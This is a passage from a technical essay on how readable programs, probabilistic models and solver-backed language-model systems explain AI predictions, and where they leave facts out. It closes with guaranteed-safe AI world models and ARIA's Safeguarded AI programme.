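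One response is to restrict the language, as early ARC systems often did by searching small languages designed for coloured grids. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, object that any such restriction will exclude programs that somebody later needs. They prefer to keep all of Python and add a library of useful functions, such as ones for finding objects or detecting symmetry, which makes common ideas short to write without ruling out others.

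The tradeoff between expressiveness and readability is harder to manage in probabilistic programs, because a system also has to do inference with each theory. Da Costa explains that it is easy to make a space of probabilistic programs very expressive, but nobody knows how to do so while keeping inference tractable, and the programs aren't always easy to interpret. He proposes a narrower class of models, which can describe a pool ball with one linear law of motion for the open table, another for each wall, and a switch between them. Because the laws are linear, people can read them and inference is relatively fast.

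Da Costa suggests capturing curved relationships with very many small linear pieces. This keeps the mathematics easy but can make a familiar law very long. For example, the robot arm's position depends on the sine of an angle, which in Python is just `sin(theta)`. Joining equally spaced points on the sine curve with straight lines takes about 70 pieces for a full circle to keep the error below 0.001.

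Making a program faster can also make it harder to read. The simplest program for a zebra puzzle tries every arrangement and prints the one that satisfies all the clues. With six houses and six attributes, a computer that checked a billion arrangements per second could need more than four years. Fast solvers use cleverer code that few people could follow. Declarative programs reduce this problem by leaving the search to one well-tested solver. A reader then has to trust the solver, but doesn't have to read it again for each new theory.

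### Rules that seem to resist code

The ARC puzzles provide the most direct evidence on which ideas are hard to put into programs. Li and colleagues trained two copies of a small language model on the same puzzles. One wrote Python programs, and the other predicted the output grids directly. Each failed on most of the puzzles the other solved, and this held when the researchers retrained both from different random starting points.

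In the largest version of the experiment, programs solved 38% of 400 test puzzles and direct prediction solved 43%. A combined system tried programs first and used direct prediction only when no program fitted the examples. It solved 56.75%, close to the average person's 60.2%. Only the answers from programs have a faithful explanation. About 9% of the programs that reproduced all the examples failed on the new grid.

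Li and colleagues also tested the models on puzzles that isolate a single concept. Code did better at counting, and direct prediction did better at judging whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical. People make that second judgment at once but would struggle to state their rule. A simple program could draw a box around the shape and test whether `width > height`, but this fails on a vertical bar ten cells tall with one stray cell in its bottom row, eleven columns to the right. The box is twelve cells wide, so the program classifies the shape as horizontal. A programmer can add an exception for stray cells, then another for diagonal lines, but the code becomes a list of special cases.

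The experiment doesn't show that readable programs for these puzzles are impossible. Li and colleagues mention a collection of handwritten programs that solve every ARC training puzzle, and they trained their direct predictor on grids that Python programs had produced. When it solved a puzzle that the program-writing model missed, there may well have been a suitable program that the search never found. With only a few hundred programs per puzzle, the program-writing model solved 4% of a private test set, compared with 18% for direct prediction.

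*ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that at the end of 2024, the best systems of either kind scored about 40% on their own, and all the top entries combined both kinds.

Jeremy Berman's system for solving ARC-AGI puzzles evolved Python functions and was a leading entry, with a score of 53.6%. In 2025 he kept the same search but replaced the functions with instructions in English. Berman writes in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* that the rules of the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are often too complex to express elegantly in Python. He says they need pattern recognition and a sense of context, and that code for them would be "unwieldy" and "brittle". In the new system, the language model Grok-4 wrote up to 40 sets of instructions per puzzle. Other copies of Grok-4 applied them to the examples so that the system could keep and revise the best ones. It scored 79.6% on the original puzzles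 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, where the previous record was 25%.

Berman acknowledges that the Python functions he gave up are deterministic and easy to test. In the new system a neural network interprets the rule, and it may not always do so correctly. He describes models that, after twenty minutes of reasoning, confidently label an object symmetrical when it plainly isn't. A model with that fault could misapply a correct instruction about symmetry.

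His scores also don't separate the effect of switching to English from the effect of using a better language model. Models had improved a great deal in the ten months between his two systems, and he reports no test of the new model with Python.

Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) later compared English rules with Python ones. In Imbue's main system, a language model explains the rule in English and then writes it in Python. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, this system solved 95.1% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Imbue also tried evolving English rules without code and found no significant gain, at considerably higher cost. So the limit Berman met in 2025 probably came from the models at least as much as from Python. The model matters more than the language here, because Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 88.1% of the puzzles without Imbue's system.

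It is hard to write a rule as code when the examples don't settle which features matter. In one of Imbue's puzzles, a red line divides each of the three example grids, with a pattern to its left. In one test grid the line is yellow and stops partway down, and in another it is green and the pattern is on its right. A program that looks for a full-height red line fits every example but fails on these test grids. A person sees a dividing line each time and hardly notices the change. Imbue's system uses a language model to judge how well each program would generalize to the test grids, and this judgment makes up 7% of the program's score.

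By December 2026, strong scores no longer required the largest models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a winning score of 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, up from 24.03% the year before. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which several agents based on an open model write and test programs for each puzzle. Its best version scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Another component then inspects the solutions and revises the proposed grids. If it changes a grid without changing the program, the program no longer explains the answer. These scores don't measure whether a person could read the programs.

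Code can also require precision where it isn't useful. Maintaining a program lowered GPT-5.5's scores on ARC-AGI-3, and Rodionov suggests that this was because building the simulator took effort away from playing. He also notes that exact replay may push an agent to model irrelevant visual details. His system handles this sensibly by letting the agent override parts of the picture that its program can't yet explain. The checker reports each override as a warning, described in the instructions as "modeling debt", so the reader can see which parts of a perfect match the theory does not account for.

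### Programs that leave some judgments to a language model

A program can use code for the parts that are easy to formalize and call a language model for the rest. *Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system of this kind. To count the sarcastic sentences in a review, a language model might write:

```
count = 0
for sentence in review:
    if is_sarcastic(sentence):
        count = count + 1
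```

A program can't detect sarcasm by calling `is_sarcastic`, because Python has no such function. One method uses a language model for steps like this. When the interpreter reaches a line it can't run, the model predicts how that line would change the program's variables, and Python continues from there. The method scored 84% on the reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, 12 points higher than chain of thought.

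If *j*₁ to *jₙ* are the language model's judgments, the prediction is

*y* = *I*(*h*)(*x*, *j*₁, …, *jₙ*).

Once the input and the judgments are fixed, the program alone determines the result, so the loop and the addition are faithful by construction. If the count is 3, exactly three sentences must be marked sarcastic in the record of judgments, and changing one of them to "not sarcastic" lowers the count to 2. But nothing in the program explains why the model judged a sentence sarcastic. If the model gives a reason, that reason, like a chain of thought, is not guaranteed to be faithful.

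Oh, Stern and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory*, apply the idea to documents such as laws and content rules. In their language, Logitext, an author marks clauses of the original text and connects them with logic. One policy defines a disruptive message *d* like this:

*d* = *C*₁ and *C*₂ and (*C*₃ or *C*₄ or *C*₅)

*C*₁ is true if the message is directed at a group, and *C*₂ is true if a characteristic such as nationality or gender defines that group. *C*₃ covers bias, including stereotypes, *C*₄ covers violence, and *C*₅ covers genocide. A language model evaluates each clause in its original wording, and a solver works out the rest.

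Oh and colleagues give the example message "Americans love ice cream." It is directed at a group defined by nationality, so *C*₁ and *C*₂ are true, and it involves neither violence nor genocide. The verdict therefore depends entirely on whether the sentence counts as a stereotype, which the language model has to decide. The formula can't settle that question, but a moderator can use it to see where the disagreement lies. The moderator can set *C*₃ to false, run the solver again and see the verdict change.

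The solver is most useful for listing possibilities. To find an example message for every combination of clauses that breaks a policy, one has to consider up to 4.2 million combinations if the policy has 22 clauses. On this kind of task, GPT-5 working alone missed more than 99% of the valid combinations that the solver could list.

The benefit is much less clear for ordinary classification. Oh and colleagues first tested 12 examples per task and later repeated some tests with 50 or 100. The table averages the later results over five legal tasks and five general language tasks.

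| Method | Legal tasks | General language tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Language model answers directly | 61% | 68% |
| Language model writes and runs a program | 29% | 51% |
| Logitext | 59% | 64% |

Logitext outperformed direct answers on seven of the ten tasks but did much worse on a few. On one legal task it scored 33%, compared with 72% for direct answers. Putting everything into code worked far worse than either approach, which fits the idea that much of a legal text is hard to formalize. Keeping the clauses in ordinary language recovered most of that loss, and the logic could still be inspected.

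Some of the remaining errors came from splitting the text into clauses. The language model sometimes misjudged a single clause but gave the right answer when given the whole text. In other cases the person marking up the text had treated a list of examples as a list of requirements.

Oh and colleagues also ran a small model 100 times on each of several messages. It usually judged a given clause either correctly every time or wrongly every time, and for most messages it misjudged at least one clause. The verdict was often still correct, because when clauses are joined by "or", one wrong value makes no difference if another is true. The correct verdict then follows logically from the recorded judgments, even though one of them is false.

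The guarantee also depends on what the language model is given. Logitext links each clause to the full document so that the model can interpret it in context. This helps with words that the document defines elsewhere, but it also means that the model could reach a verdict on the whole message first and then judge the clauses to match. The solver would still calculate the verdict from the clauses, but that verdict would already have been decided, much as with a hard-coded program. Giving the model only the clause and the message would make this harder, but the model would misinterpret some clauses.

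### A trained predictor inside a theory

Some parts of the world, such as what makes a face look familiar, may have no known short description. The Scientist AI proposal lets a theory specify a trained predictor for such a part as a "last resort". The proposal's prior favours short theories, which should keep these predictors rare. A penalty on length discourages opaque theories but isn't enough to prevent them.

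A readable program of 1,000 characters takes up 8,000 bits. A program that contains a network with 76,000 weights of 16 bits each is about 1.2 million bits longer, so its prior weight is smaller by a factor of about 2 to the power of 1.2 million. This penalty stays the same however much data there is. If the program with the network gives each observation twice the probability that the readable program does, its relative weight doubles with each observation, and the two programs have equal weight after about 1.2 million observations. A system that learns from text or video would have far more data than that.

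A theory can also avoid most of the penalty by leaving out the weights and including only a script that trains a network on all earlier observations and uses it to predict the next one. A script of 200 lines, each 40 characters long, takes up 64,000 bits, however large the network it creates. Adding three zeros to the number of units in a layer lengthens the script by only 24 bits. The script is short, readable and faithful by construction, but a reader learns how the predictor was made and almost nothing about why it makes a particular prediction.

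Searching for short descriptions can even lead to neural networks that nobody can read, as it does in CompressARC. For each puzzle, the system starts with random weights and adjusts them to make the description of that puzzle as short as possible. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) explains that the space of ordinary programs is too large to search for the shortest one, so the system searches a space of neural networks, where it can improve the weights gradually. CompressARC solved 20% of a set of original ARC puzzles without any earlier training.

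Even a very short program can be hard to read if its language is opaque, as with the symbols that the Neural Theorizer learned. In *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*, Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues (2026) trained one network that invents its own symbols and another that runs them. The program for shifting a sequence four places to the left was `231 476 231`. For five places it was `231 476 476`, and for one place it was `231`. A reader can guess that 231 shifts by one place and 476 by two, which also fits the program for eight places, `231 231 231 231 476 476`. But after its search the system runs a weighted blend of symbols, so the printed list is only a rounded version of what it runs.

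Practical systems often penalize complexity much less than Scientist AI's prior does. In Imbue's system, simplicity makes up only 3% of a program's score and is measured by the program's length and the number of fixed constants and colours in it. Imbue rewards simplicity because simpler programs were slightly more likely to be right on new grids, not to make programs readable.

How much a trained predictor harms a theory's readability depends largely on how many inputs it has. If a theory of crop yields uses a network only to turn rainfall into growth, a reader can plot the growth for every plausible amount of rain. With two inputs, the reader would need a map. An ARC grid of 30 by 30 cells with ten colours has 10⁹⁰⁰ possible states, which no plot can cover. Limiting the number of inputs to each learned part would therefore keep a theory readable more directly than limiting its length, although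 a theory with hundreds of such curves would still be too much to read.

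## Facts and variables the program leaves out

A program covers only the facts, objects and causes that someone put into it, even if anyone can read it. The bell program's only input is the day, so it predicts a ring on day 21 even if a workman took the bell down on day 20. The code still explains that prediction completely. Readers can easily miss this kind of fault because they can check every line without thinking of the workman.

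### What a missing fact means

Every formal language needs a convention for statements that a program neither contains nor can derive. Datalog, the language of facts and rules that Lyu and colleagues used for some general-knowledge questions, treats them as false (the closed-world assumption). A theorem prover for first-order logic usually leaves them undecided (the open-world assumption). Python stops with an error when it reaches an undefined name, unless the programmer has supplied a default value.

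The closed-world assumption suits a railway timetable, because a train missing from the timetable doesn't run. It is dangerous for a medical record, where a blank under "allergies" may only mean that nobody asked the patient.

Many records are complete in some respects and not in others. Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026), in *ClosureBench*, give the example of a service whose record shows that it passed its unit tests but contains nothing about approval for deployment. A reader can conclude that the service has no approval only if the list of approvals is complete. A local closed-world assumption specifies which lists are complete and treats anything missing from the others as unknown.

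Belardinelli and colleagues wrote each case in three versions, with the same facts and rules but a different convention stated in the prompt. In 192 cases the convention changes the answer. Of the six language models they tested, Llama 4 Maverick got all three versions right in 99.3% of these cases, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 77.4%, and Llama 4 Scout in 18.2%. DeepSeek V4 Pro often wrongly answered "unknown" when the prompt had declared the relevant list complete. A solver doesn't make this mistake, because it applies its convention every time. But somebody has to choose the convention and declare which lists are complete, and the solver can't check whether they are.

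### Would a pear sink in water?

The pear question from Lyu and colleagues' experiments shows how much can happen outside the program. In simplified form, and supposing that the language model remembers a pear's density as 0.6 grams per cubic centimetre, the Datalog program is:

```
density("pear", 0.6).
density("water", 1.0).
sinks(X) :- density(X, D), density("water", W), D > W.
```

The sign `:-` means "if", so the last line is the rule that a thing sinks if it is denser than water. Since 0.6 is less than 1.0, the solver can't derive `sinks("pear")`, and the answer is no.

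The solver only compares the two densities, which the language model supplied from memory. If the model had supplied 1.1 for the pear, the answer would have been yes, and the program would have been just as faithful an explanation of it. A reader can look up the density of a pear, which is an advantage over a number hidden inside a network, but the program doesn't show why the model wrote 0.6.

Under the closed-world assumption, the program also answers no when a fact it needs is missing. If we delete the first line, the answer is still no, but only because the program contains no density for a pear. It would also answer that a stone doesn't sink, because it has no density for a stone either. The program has only one kind of water, although some things that sink in a lake float in very salty water.

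### General-knowledge questions since 2023

StrategyQA consists of questions like this. It is the one dataset on which Lyu and colleagues' method did worse than a chain of thought, scoring 63.0% against 72.5%. Codex scored 63.9% when it answered directly without writing any reasoning, so translating the questions into code did not help. Voting over 40 samples widened the gap between the method and a chain of thought to 65.2% against 79.8%.

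Lyu and colleagues examined the questions that only the chain of thought got right. They attributed 29% of the errors to syntax, 17% to irrelevant subquestions, 10% to wrongly recalled knowledge, and 10% to faulty reasoning from knowledge to answer. They blamed the scarcity of Datalog in Codex's training data, but also noted that many StrategyQA questions are difficult because the facts are hard to find, and a solver helps little with that.

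A later experiment partly separates these two explanations. Chen (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning*, had small language models write premises and translate them for a solver, while a filter blocked any token that would break the solver's grammar. The filter cut the share of questions without an answer from 17.8% to 1.5% and raised accuracy from 48.5% to 54.5%. A chain of thought still scored higher, at 60.6%. Chen attributes the remaining gap mainly to translations that ran but had the wrong meaning. For example, one premise might contain "1519" and another "16th century", which the solver can't compare.

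Codex and the Llama 2 model in Chen's experiment are long out of date, so their scores are mostly of historical interest. More recent systems can look facts up instead of relying on a model's memory. *NeSy-RAG* (2026) combines retrieved text with symbolic reasoning and detects when it has too few facts to answer. It reports 61.1% accuracy, against 42.8% for a smaller language model and 53.7% for a larger one, both of which answered from retrieved text without the symbolic part. The symbolic system might also improve with a larger model. Retrieval would improve the explanation in the pear example too, because the 0.6 would come with a source the reader could open, although a neural network would still decide which sources were relevant.

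### Asking a language model for the missing facts

A system can also use a language model to supply whatever a program lacks. In *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic*, Cotnareanu, Chetelat and colleagues (2026) removed some commonsense facts from true-or-false logic problems. A method that relied on a solver alone then did no better than guessing, scoring 43% on FOLIO, a set of problems in everyday English, and 50% on the family stories of CLUTRR.

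The system ARGOS starts with a list of everything the solver can derive. A language model then writes new rules that begin from items on the list, such as "if the arctic fox's coat turns white in winter, it reflects the sun". The same model rates whether each rule is common sense and relevant, and ARGOS adds the first rule that passes. With three small or older open models, ARGOS scored between 70% and 81% on FOLIO and between 76% and 78% on CLUTRR. Voting over 20 chains of thought scored between 66% and 77% on FOLIO and between 59% and 69% on CLUTRR.

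Anyone can read the added rules and reject a bad one, but ARGOS counts a rule as common sense if the language model rates it as true without any context, so the solver will rely on the model's misconceptions. Cotnareanu and colleagues found no added rule that spoiled a CLUTRR problem, but CLUTRR is about family relations, which follow fixed rules, unlike most subjects. ARGOS also accepts some answers without the solver. In each round the language model answers the question five times, and ARGOS accepts the majority answer if enough of the five agree. The program doesn't explain those answers, even when it contains sensible rules.

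Sometimes a solver's failure shows that the program is missing something. *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals* (2025) describes a planner that could find no plan for a task with a microwave because its list of actions didn't include starting the microwave. A language model identified the missing action, and the planner tried again. The omission was noticed because it blocked every plan. If the program had lacked the rule that metal doesn't belong in a microwave, the planner would have returned a dangerous plan without reporting an error.

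### When every theory in the set is false

Probabilistic programs allow for chance, but omitted causes are still a problem for them. In the earlier lamp example, theory A gives a 0.9 chance of a light and has a prior of 0.2, while theory B gives a 0.5 chance and has a prior of 0.8. Suppose the lamp runs on a battery, which neither theory includes.

While the battery is good, the lamp lights on 18 of 20 presses. Each light multiplies the odds of A against B by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each dark result multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The prior odds were 0.25, so they are now

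0.25 × 1.8¹⁸ × 0.2² ≈ 393.

That gives A a posterior of 0.997, and the predicted chance of a light is 0.90. Then the battery runs out and the next ten presses are all dark. The odds of A against B fall to 393 × 0.2¹⁰, or about 0.00004, so B has a posterior of 0.99996. The predicted chance of a light is now 0.5, and it will stay there however many more times someone presses the switch.

The posteriors always add up to 1 because Bayes' rule divides the probability only among the theories in the set. B's posterior of 0.99996 means that B is almost certainly true if one of the two theories is true, but neither theory is true here.

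More data may only make the system more confident in a false theory. Suppose a lamp with no battery trouble lights on 70% of presses. After 70 lights in 100 presses, B has a posterior probability of 0.9998 and the system predicts a 0.5 chance of lighting. Equal weights would have given exactly 0.7, but Bayes' rule moves away from them because it assumes that only one of the theories can be true. Stacking, which chooses weights for the accuracy of the combined prediction, would settle near equal weights here. It wouldn't correct the prediction for the lamp with battery trouble, because no mixture of 0.9 and 0.5 comes near zero.

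### Checking, reserving and abstaining

A system can raise an alarm when results are too unlikely under its predictions. Before the battery ran out, the weighted average gave three dark results in a row a probability of about 1 in 760, and ten in a row about 1 in 400,000. A monitor with a reasonable threshold would have raised an alarm by the third or fourth dark result.

Whether the monitor detects the fault depends on what it checks, though. The lamp lit on 18 of the 30 presses. Theory B predicts 15, give or take about 3, so a check of the total would find nothing unusual. The fault appears only in the order of the results, which someone has to think to check. An alarm also wouldn't identify the missing cause, since a broken bulb would give ten dark presses too.

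Another remedy is to reserve some probability for theories that nobody has written yet. Suppose the system reserves 5% after the first 20 presses. The unwritten theories make no predictions, so their chance of a light could be anything from 0 to 1, and the prediction of 0.90 becomes a range from 0.85 to 0.90. The true chance was about to fall to zero, so a reserve of 5% was far too small. The data can't determine how large the reserve should be, because Bayes' rule can't raise or lower the weight of a theory that makes no predictions. Economists call uncertainty Knightian when nobody can attach a definite probability to it.

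A system can also abstain when it lacks the facts for an answer, but it will then sometimes decline questions it could have answered. In a version of the ClosureBench test where models had to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information, three of the better models asked for more information in 21% to 23% of the cases where the missing fact already justified a denial. To abstain, the system must also detect that a fact is missing. The pear program would never abstain, because the language model has filled in both densities, and neither would the two lamp theories, because both always give a probability.

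### Objects that nobody listed

Some probabilistic languages allow for objects that the program doesn't list individually. Milch, Marthi and colleagues (2005), in *BLOG*, introduced a language for defining probabilities over worlds that may contain any number of objects, and where it may be unclear whether two observations concern the same object. Ferris's slides about the language, also titled *BLOG*, give the example of an urn that holds an unknown number of balls, each equally likely to be blue or green. Someone repeatedly draws a ball, sees its colour wrongly 20% of the time, and puts it back. The problem is to infer how many balls the urn holds and whether the same ball was drawn twice.

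To keep the arithmetic short, suppose there are either one or two balls, with equal probability, and the observer reports blue and then green. With one ball, exactly one of the reports must be wrong, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for this order. With two balls, there is an even chance that the second draw picks the same ball, which again gives 0.16, and an even chance that it picks the other, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The average is 0.205. The probability of two balls is therefore

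0.205 / (0.16 + 0.205) ≈ 0.56.

The program has inferred something about a ball that it doesn't name. A BLOG program can do this for any number of balls, or of aircraft in a tracking problem. But the programmer still has to decide what kinds of object can exist. If a tracking program allows any number of aircraft but no birds, it will classify a flock of birds as aircraft or as errors in the data.

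### A small program for each question

A system can write a new program for each question and include only what seems relevant, instead of writing one program for everything. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* that people reason roughly this way, and they built a system to test the idea.

Let *A* be the answer, *τ* the description of the problem and *K* everything the reasoner knows. Calculating with all of *K* would take far too long, so the system selects a relevant part *K*′ and turns it into a small program *M*:

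*P*(*A* | *τ*, *K*) ≈ *P*(*A* | *τ*, *K*′) ≈ *P*(*A* | *M*)

A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, does every step up to *M*. It translates the observations and questions into code. It then writes eight descriptions of the background, each with a list of which variables depend on which, and scores them. It writes a probabilistic program from the best one. An ordinary inference algorithm runs the program and calculates the answer.

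Wong and colleagues tested the system on short stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. After reading the results of some matches, people judged the athletes' strength, their effort or shooting accuracy in a particular match, and who would win the next one. In the first experiment, with 78 people, the stories explained how strength and the other variables affect the result. In the second, with 80 people, the stories only named the main variables. In the third, 20 people judged nine stories that each included an extra remark by an earlier participant, for example that an athlete had taken an energy drink.

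In all three experiments, the system's answers generally resembled people's about as closely as one half of the participants resembled the other half. The system matched people's answers more closely than the same language model did alone, with or without a chain of thought. Its advantage was largest in the third experiment, but in biathlon the system and the model alone did about equally well. The researchers measured resemblance to human judgment rather than accuracy because the athletes were invented and had no true strength. They also didn't compare the system with newer reasoning models, which they expected to do better on these tasks.

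The third experiment was only partly open-ended. Participants wrote 81 remarks, and the researchers kept nine, preferring remarks about a single athlete to general ones, such as that it was raining. The system also had trouble with remarks about time, such as one about an injury that affects only later matches, until the researchers gave it an example of how to order events.

For a pulled shoulder muscle, the system wrote code that amounts to this:

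```
if pulled_muscle_before(athlete, match):
    strength = strength * 0.7
```

A reader can see that the injury reduces the athlete's strength by 30%, and can change the 0.7 and run the program again. But the 0.7, like the pear's density, came from the language model, and nothing in the program supports it.

The choice of variables is harder to check than their values. To represent a remark that a canoe racer was a newcomer, one program defined an inexperienced racer as someone with both low strength and low effort. It had no variable for technique, so it could not represent a strong, hard-working beginner who paddles badly. Readers who know about canoeing may notice the omission, but in an unfamiliar subject they would need to know what the language model left out, and the finished program has no record of that. The program faithfully explains the step from *M* to *A*, but not how an opaque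 network produced the contents of *M*.

### Proofs of safety that depend on a world model

An omitted cause matters most when people rely on a program to rule out harm. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that AI systems in dangerous roles should come with a quantitative safety guarantee. In their approach, a world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

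The proof holds only relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the model to cover all future effects that matter to the specification, though it may ignore everything else. They grade world models by how much safety each kind would provide if researchers could build it:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data and the system's design |
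| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A trained generator of causal models, tested by whether it gives enough weight to models that people have written |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of physical laws |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

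Probabilistic programs written by language models could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people check them. Dalrymple and colleagues expect predictive accuracy to be one of the main difficulties.

Dalrymple and colleagues raise the objection that the world may be too complex for any model to be accurate enough. Physics alone would not be enough, since whether a molecule is poisonous also depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws. Human behavior is even harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of it could be both readable and highly accurate, and note that such a model would itself amount to a general AI. *AI and World Models* (2026) favors using world models for safety, but argues that they must cover the social and mental worlds as well as the physical one, and that engineers should build them without neural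 networks. If both are right, the approach needs a kind of model that may be impossible to build.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using a model that lists everything a pedestrian might do. The verifier then has to show that a car is safe in every case. This removes the need to predict accurately what people will do, but it creates a new closed-world problem, because the proof doesn't cover actions missing from the list. The list would have to include leaping in front of the car for the proof to cover it, but if pedestrians might leap at any moment, no car can be proved safe driving past a pavement at normal speed.

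They also reply that a guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most *ε* at each step, then a system with a proof of safety over *n* steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − *ε*)*ⁿ*.

Over 1,000 steps, this gives 99.9% if *ε* is one in a million, but only 37% if *ε* is one in a thousand. The guarantee therefore depends on the estimate of *ε*, and a model's past record may be a poor basis for that estimate. The lamp theories predicted well for 20 presses and then failed completely. Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, that predictive accuracy alone can't establish that a world model is safe, because small errors can spread into decisions and persist through later updates.

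Another reply is that an AI system capable of causing a catastrophe would need to plan reliably in the real world, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is the weakest of the replies, because a guarantee has to cover every course of events the system could cause, while a harmful plan requires predicting only one. The dangerous system's model might also be a neural network that nobody can read or check.

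Their last reply is more convincing. Every method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit so that people can examine them. Relying on a million-mile test drive also means assuming that other drivers will keep behaving as they did during the test, but that assumption may not appear in the test report. Writing an assumption down doesn't make it true, but it gives critics something definite to dispute.

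### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice, and it has changed course. David Dalrymple led it from its start, and Nora Ammann has since taken over. Its original aims were to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

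*Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis (Ammann, May 2026), explains that ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the plan and moved its £18 million to tools for formal modeling and proof. AI had progressed faster than expected, and an international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), the programme's director said that many of the abilities the cancelled work was meant to develop would probably arrive soon anyway.

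The programme runs until the end of 2027 and is starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page announces £22 million for eight projects on whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are correct. Ammann cites an earlier success in a US military research programme, where components with formal proofs, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers, even aboard a helicopter with a crew. Software suits the method, though a failure to model the wider world was not ARIA's reason for choosing it. The code and the rules of its programming language determine most of what a program does, so a model of it can leave out much less than a model of a city or an economy. A proof about software may still omit something, such as a fault in the hardware.

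Ammann plans to extend the work to energy grids, transport and medical devices. As AI takes over more of the proving, she writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to check. The programme is therefore also funding tools for finding hidden assumptions, and monitors that compare observations with the model while a system is running. For scientific models of subjects with uncertain causes, such as climate and epidemics, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. That is a much weaker guarantee, because a consistent model can still leave out an important cause.
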